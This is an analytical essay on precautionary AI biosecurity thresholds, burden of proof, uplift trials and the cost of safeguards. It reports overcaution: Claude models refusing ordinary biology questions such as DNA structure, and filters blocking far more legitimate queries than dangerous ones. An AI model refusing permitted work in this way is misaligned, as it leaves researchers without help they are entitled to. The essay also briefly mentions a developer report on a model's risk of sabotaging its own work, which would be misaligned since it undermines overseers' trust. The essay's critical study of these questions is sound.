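A cannot-rule-out determination depends on the tests as much as on the model. If Anthropic had used a harder test and Opus 4 had failed it, the company could have released the same model under the older protections. The determination still provides some information about the model, since Opus 4 scored higher than its predecessor and impressed experienced testers, but it doesn't establish how likely the model is to be dangerous. If a developer applies safeguards whenever it sees a one-in-ten chance of danger, and its estimates are sound, it will apply them to many harmless models.

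News reports often lose this distinction. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025) first said the decision underscored "how powerful and potentially dangerous" AI systems had become, and only then quoted Anthropic's statement that it could not clearly rule out the risk. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a TIME article as reporting that evaluators "found" the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Although "might" preserves the doubt, "found" presents a failure to rule out the risk as a discovery.

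Anthropic shares responsibility with journalists. The same post quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that a user could try to make something like COVID and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card states that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities" and could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, but the main text says only that Anthropic treats the model that way to be conservative. Anyone who reads only the summary will think the tests found the model dangerous, which they did not.

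### A cyber threshold settled in 25 days

This kind of doubt can be resolved quickly. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. In biology, however, Anthropic was still treating CB-1 as reached, as a precaution, more than fifteen months after releasing Opus 4.

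The kind of evidence available probably explains much of the difference. A model can attack a simulated network within hours, and the attack either works or fails without hurting anybody. In biology, a conclusive test would require making part of a weapon, which would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how closely these resemble the real thing.

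The Astra case shows that a precaution can prove necessary. It doesn't show that the biological precautions will, because one case is weak evidence of how often such doubts prove justified. A capability is also easier to confirm than to rule out, because a few successful attacks can establish that it exists, while establishing its absence requires many failures under conditions in which success should have been possible.

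### Whether the trigger can only tighten

Critics can object that safeguards introduced under uncertainty will stay, because nobody has a reason to remove the uncertainty. The history of Opus 4 gives this some support. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still evaluating the model and might remove the ASL-3 protections if they proved unnecessary. Opus 4, with its classifiers off, was then among the models in Active Site's trial, which found no clear benefit to novices. But by the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released more capable models, and the results did not directly apply to them. Anthropic added in its September 2026 card that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff, but it makes Anthropic less likely to remove the safeguards.

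Safeguards can still loosen without a reversal. Anthropic exempts vetted biologists from some of its filters, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company relaxed the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026.

A developer can also change the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web, the old version covered a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Two weeks later, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards fell short of the threshold but could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the old criterion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that the new wording considers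 only one route to danger, the replacement of scarce experts.

Anthropic's best reply is that it gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider safeguards anyway, restricting biology research that could also help an attacker, so the change did not simply free the company from a burden. But the change made the threshold less useful as a public commitment, because outsiders cannot hold a developer to protections it adopts by choice.

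### Whether weak tests pay

In principle, the trigger gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a developer that cannot show its model to be harmless has to pay for safeguards and annoy some of its customers. This works only if the developer tests at all, and a rule that applies only to companies that look for danger puts the careful ones at a disadvantage. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or report too little. They found in June 2025 that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no information on whether they tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic, by contrast, described ten biological tests of Opus 4.

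The reply is to require every developer of sufficiently capable models to test them, and to treat missing results like unclear ones. Independent testers would also help, because a company that writes, runs and grades its own tests controls every stage of the decision.

Even Anthropic applies the rule differently to its two thresholds. When it is unsure whether a model has reached CB-1, it treats the threshold as reached. It was also unsure about Mythos 5 and CB-2, but it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, while admitting that this judgement was much less clear than before. That decision does not necessarily break the 2025 rule, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February 2026. But under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to judge whether the model was sufficiently far below CB-2, and a "much less clear" judgement does little to show that it was.

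Anthropic responded differently to the same problem in AI research, where it has a threshold for models that could automate the work. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. Unlike a yes-or-no classification, such a report can show how much doubt remains.

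### Biologists whose questions go unanswered

Safeguards most immediately hinder people doing ordinary biology. Bede Constantinides, who wrote the bede.im comparison with Joshua Quick, reports that an earlier version of Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "*k*-mer", a short stretch of genetic sequence, but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses the same week. He thought that the situation had since improved but that Opus 5.5 was a step backwards. According to the notice he received with its refusal, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and these could sometimes flag work close to biology research. His examples don't show how often this happens, though in Mahato's tests, two other Claude models refused about a third of legitimate questions.

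A filter will unavoidably block some legitimate questions, because attackers are so rare. Suppose biologists ask a million legitimate questions and attackers ask 20 dangerous ones, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous questions but only 1% of the legitimate ones. It will block 19 dangerous questions and 10,000 legitimate ones. More than 99.8% of the blocked questions will be legitimate, even though the filter is very accurate by most standards.

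Anthropic replies that its ASL-3 measures target a narrow class of information and help that extends over many steps, not single facts that anyone can look up. Vetted organisations can also get exemptions, but these help established institutions most, since Anthropic said in 2025 that they were for organisations it already had a relationship with. A student or a small laboratory may find it easier to use an open model, as Constantinides did. If so, the closed developer loses a customer and its refusal does little to protect the public, at least for questions that open models answer equally well.

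Safeguards justify the burden they place on users only if they are running. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms on which outside contractors rated its models. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on those platforms. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. During those eleven months, however, biologists with harmless questions were still subject to the filter.

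### What a sharper rule would require

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written mostly by researchers at Amazon, proposes replacing "cannot rule out" with a statistical rule fixed in advance. The developer first defines who counts as a non-expert and which stages of an attack the plans must cover. One group of participants then writes plans with only a search engine, and a second group writes them with the model. A third group writes plans without the model and revises them with its help on a second day. Experts mark the plans without knowing who had help.

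Uplift counts as material if, on at least one measure of plan quality, it is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. The framework also has criteria for how often experts rate the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, how often the model gives interactive technical guidance, and how likely the plans are to succeed. The model exceeds the overall threshold only if it exceeds all these criteria.

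The Amazon team tested the rule on a model before release, with 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon. The team found no material uplift in biology, although experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better for 19% of the plans written with the model, above the framework's limit of 10%. It found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The developers trained the model further to address this, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. A rule like this gives developers a clear way to pass, which the cannot-rule-out trigger lacks.

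However, the rule requires whoever suspects danger to prove it. If a model's true benefit is exactly ten points on a 100-point scale, the measured benefit will fall below ten by chance in about half of all trials. To rule out a benefit of that size, the developer would need the upper end of the confidence interval to be below ten. The biology trial compared 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who did not. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the 95% interval would extend about seven points either side of the result.

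| Measured gain | 95% interval | Does it meet the framework's ten-point condition? | Does it exclude a ten-point gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −5 to 9 | No | Yes |
| 8 points | 1 to 15 | No | No |
| 12 points | 5 to 19 | Yes | No |
| 20 points | 13 to 27 | Yes | No; the gain is clearly larger |

The two approaches disagree on the second row. Under the framework, the result would count as no material uplift, while a cautious developer would say they could not rule it out. A trial of this size would exclude a ten-point gain about four times in five if the model made no difference, but only about three times in ten if the true gain were five points. A more precise rule therefore has to set an upper limit on tolerable uplift, and the trial must be large enough to show that a harmless model stays below it.

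The framework recommends safeguards and a new test whenever a model shows material uplift or exceeds one of the supporting limits, which is a more cautious standard than its overall threshold. The biology results exceeded two of those limits, so the recommendation would apply there even though the main result was negative.

Running such a study for every release would be difficult. The team invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and experts marked each plan between four and six times. The study measured only written plans, because nobody could carry them out. The rule is more precise than "cannot rule out", but it covers only how well people describe an attack. A model that passes could still help someone in the lab in ways the markers did not foresee.

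## Who has to prove what, and when to act before proof

Most decisions about safeguards come before anyone has run a study large enough to rule out a dangerous level of uplift. The outcome then depends on who has to prove their case. While the evidence is inconclusive, a model gets safeguards if developers must show that it is safe, but is released without them if critics must show that it is dangerous.

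### What each side asks for

Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who claim there is a danger, quoting Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They ask for a robust test of a sound threat model, meaning an account of who could do harm and how. But in the final version of their review, published in June 2025, they call biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and add that it would be irresponsible to dismiss it.

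The weakness of this position is that its evidence ages quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the review first appeared in December 2024, and that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its high-risk level. The post overstates the change by calling it a reversal. OpenAI was predicting that its models would soon cross the threshold, and when Anthropic strengthened its safeguards a month later, it called the decision precautionary. Still, a review of current models can lose much of its relevance within months.

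Some people who know about the 2026 models also hold the sceptical view. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said in September 2026 that models such as Claude had a relatively limited net effect on present biological risk, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on New York Times reporting. He added that this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology. Endy was giving his expert judgement rather than reporting a new measurement.

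Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding proof before acting favours inaction. A high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, because those risks are hard to measure and AI companies hold much of the relevant information. The paper notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. But the warnings in these examples all turned out to be right, so the examples cannot show how often early warnings are right.

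In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules. If a government sets the threshold for registration badly, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, but that is a small burden compared with the benefit of knowing which advanced models exist.

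In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe a dilemma. Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. They want policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. They would also count modelling and historical comparison as evidence, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The nuclear comparison is only partly convincing, because those predictions rest on well-tested physics and there is no comparable theory of how written advice leads to success in the laboratory. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the dilemma over when to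 act is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

These positions are more compatible than they seem. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani both co-wrote the review by Peppin and colleagues. A person can consistently think that the evidence shows little present danger and that governments should require developers to look for danger.

### Believing, preparing and restricting

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what to believe about the risk, what to prepare for, and what to restrict. Residents of a river town can, without contradicting themselves, believe that a flood is unlikely this year, keep sandbags anyway, and evacuate only when the water reaches a certain mark.

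| Question | Example | Cost of a mistake | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to believe | Do 2026 models help novices in the laboratory? | Later decisions rest on a bad estimate | Whatever the evidence makes most likely, with its uncertainty |
| What to prepare | Trials, tested safeguards, plans for an outbreak | Wasted money and staff time | A plausible threat model |
| What to restrict | Blocking biology questions, withholding a model | Lost research and lost access | Enough evidence to justify the cost to users |

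People don't have to meet a burden of proof before revising their beliefs, so the weak laboratory result should affect their estimate of the danger whatever they think about regulation. Modest evidence is enough to justify preparation, because preparing is fairly cheap and takes time. Restrictions need more evidence, because they affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

Some preparations make sense whichever side is right about AI. Steph Guerra of RAND recommends stronger controls on sales of synthetic DNA and better surveillance for new pathogens, according to El Destape's *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?*, an Argentine news article. Both measures would also help against an attacker who had never used a chatbot. David Bellamy, a researcher quoted in the same article, thinks the real obstacles are materials, equipment and technical knowledge. If he is right, controls on materials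 protect the public more than controls on information.

### When acting early pays

A simple rule shows how the standard of proof should vary with the cost of a measure. Act early when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*.

Here *p* is the probability that models have the dangerous capability in the coming year. *H* is the extra harm to expect that year if they have it and nobody acts, allowing for the chance that nobody attempts an attack. *s* is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and *C* is the burden the measure imposes, including lost research.

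Suppose that *H* is $10 billion. A sceptic puts *p* at 2% and a worried person puts it at 40%. They are considering two measures. One is to restrict biology questions immediately. The other is to run trials and keep tested safeguards ready, which averts less harm because the safeguards start only after a trial gives a warning.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Share of harm averted | Cost | Expected benefit if *p* is 2% | Expected benefit if *p* is 40% |
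|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run trials and keep safeguards ready | 15% | $20 million | $30 million | $600 million |
| Restrict now | 30% | $500 million | $60 million | $1.2 billion |

Both people should pay for the trials and safeguards, although they disagree twentyfold about the danger. Only the worried person should restrict now. Getting ready is worthwhile if *p* is above 1.3%, while restricting is worthwhile only above 17%. (The sums leave out the cost of running the safeguards after a warning, but including it would not change any of these four verdicts.)

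Preparation also makes waiting more reasonable. Once safeguards are ready, restricting immediately prevents only another 15% of the harm and costs another $480 million, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 32%.

The two sides probably disagree most about *p*, particularly whether a model can get people through the physical work. Their estimates seem to be closer once they assume that it can. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, a senior author on Active Site's trial, estimated the danger if AI crossed the threshold described earlier for help with both making a virus and planning an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. The median estimates from the six specialists and five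 superforecasters who reviewed his work showed a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

This agreement may exist partly because the reviewers had read Righetti's analysis. Even people who agree on the most likely value of *H* can be very uncertain about it. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths in this scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If *H* were $100 billion, the restriction in the example would be worthwhile at any *p* above 1.7%. If *H* were $1 billion, the restriction would never be worthwhile, because its benefit would be only $300 million even if the danger were certain.

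The rule is easy to abuse, since anyone who names a large enough harm can justify almost any measure. Peppin and colleagues' demand for a threat model protects well against this by making people explain how the harm would happen and why the measure would prevent it. For example, restricting a closed model prevents much less harm once an open-weight model has caught up.

### Lead time and releases that cannot be withdrawn

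Righetti makes the strongest recent case for acting early, because he accepts the weak laboratory result and still wants developers to prepare. In his essay for METR, he distinguishes the date when a developer must start building safeguards from the date when those safeguards must work reliably. The gap may be months, since classifiers for dangerous questions probably took teams of engineers that long to develop. Using safeguards early also lets developers find out which harmless questions the safeguards block by mistake.

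Righetti proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that developers run on every model. Each trial would cover several models and check whether the benchmarks are still reasonably accurate. The next table shows how long a dangerous capability could go without safeguards if it appeared just after a trial began. It assumes that a trial takes two months, and uses invented figures of one month for analysis and six months for new safeguards.

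| Time between the starts of trials | Safeguards already built | Safeguards begun after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 9 months | 15 months |
| One year | 15 months | 21 months |

Building safeguards in advance saves as much time as doubling the number of trials. Even the best case leaves a nine-month gap. Active Site took almost six months to publish its results, and a similar delay would add about five months to every figure.

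Righetti thinks that capable staff for more trials are harder to find than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can reuse benchmarks, but models now beat most of them within months. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions or that government institutes could run the trials. He also thinks researchers should start piloting studies of experts now because these will be harder to design.

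Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the first trial's price, which is little compared with the harms under discussion. But unless the trials included many more people, they could still miss a doubling of novices' success rate.

The proposal also depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a closed model's safeguards are too weak, its developer can strengthen them. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He does not extend this reasoning to releases that a developer cannot withdraw, to cases where the danger between trials would be too great, or to long gaps between trials.

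The sceptic in the earlier example gave a 2% chance to a capability that would do $10 billion of harm a year. At those odds, nine months of exposure from a closed model has an expected cost of $150 million. If an open-weight model would go on doing harm for five years, until other defences caught up, its expected cost would be $1 billion. If waiting for a trial costs $300 million in lost use, and the trial would reliably reveal the danger, the sceptic should release the closed model and delay the open one. The argument for delay mostly disappears if an equally capable open model is already available.

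### Where each default fails

Precautionary restrictions are at their worst when no evidence could ever relax them. If they stay until someone shows that the next model is harmless, they will stay forever, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Meanwhile, they hamper biologists. Sørensen writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's recent limits on biology have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists. She doesn't give a count, but her impression fits the refusals that biologists have reported elsewhere.

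A permanent restriction would also discourage research, because nobody has much reason to spend $1.9 million on a trial that cannot change the decision. Each restriction could instead have an expiry date, and the people who impose it could say in advance which result would end it. A reassuring trial might come too late to justify relaxing the rules for the newest model, but it could justify relaxing them for the models it tested and weaker ones.

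A demand for proof is least useful when only an attack could meet it. Someone can reject written tests because they involve no laboratory work, and laboratory trials because they use harmless substitutes. That leaves only trials with real pathogens, which would be dangerous and probably illegal. Peppin and colleagues ask for less than this, namely realistic tests with proper controls. But nobody can safely test the whole chain of steps they want researchers to analyse, so they too will have to accept estimates for some of them.

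Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate the danger of relying on a clean record. Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. The example is a good reason not to rely on a clean record when failures are rare and severe, but clean records should still count for something, because otherwise no technology could ever earn trust. Challenger's engineers also had warnings to act on, not just the possibility that something might go wrong.

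People who demand proof can avoid their worst case by naming a result that would change their minds and that a lawful, affordable study could produce. Forecasters did this when they said in advance how a repeat of the laboratory trial would change their estimates.

Neither developers nor advocates of restriction should carry the burden of proof for every decision. Unnecessary restrictions do steady damage, but someone can usually lift them, whereas no one can undo an epidemic or the release of an open model. It therefore makes sense to place the burden on developers for releases they cannot withdraw, and on advocates of restriction for burdensome limits that developers could add later.

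### What the absence of known attacks shows

Transformer noted in early 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. The article argues that the risk still needs investigating, because agents might make it easier for people who want to cause harm to do so.

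The lack of attacks does rule out some alarming claims. If AI had been causing an average of two detectable attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be about one in 400. Chatbots have evidently not made biological attacks easy enough to become common.

Three years is too short to reveal much smaller risks. Righetti's estimates imply a 99.5% chance of three years with no epidemic caused by a lone attacker if models lack the dangerous capability, and a 97.0% chance if they have it. Three years without such an epidemic are therefore little evidence that models lack the capability. It would take about 300 years without one for the record alone to be strong evidence against an annual risk of 1%.

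Attacks were also rare before AI, for reasons that may have little to do with information. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera collected nine reasons practitioners gave for why biological weapons are rare. The biologist François Belloux told El Destape that such weapons are hard to aim and logistically complicated, so people who want to kill have better options. If few people want to use these weapons, a lack of attacks is weak evidence of what models can do, but a dangerous capability would also cause less harm than the number of people with access to it suggests.

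The record of known attacks is also incomplete, because some attempts fail unnoticed or are hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon, and the company banned accounts. Enikos reports that some requests about pathogens seem to have come from state laboratories abroad.

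These cases show that scientists had asked Claude for help with research that can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, so the cases are not evidence of five prevented attacks. Finding out who the scientists were, what they were trying to do, and whether the model's answers would have made a difference could reveal more about the risk than another year without an attack.
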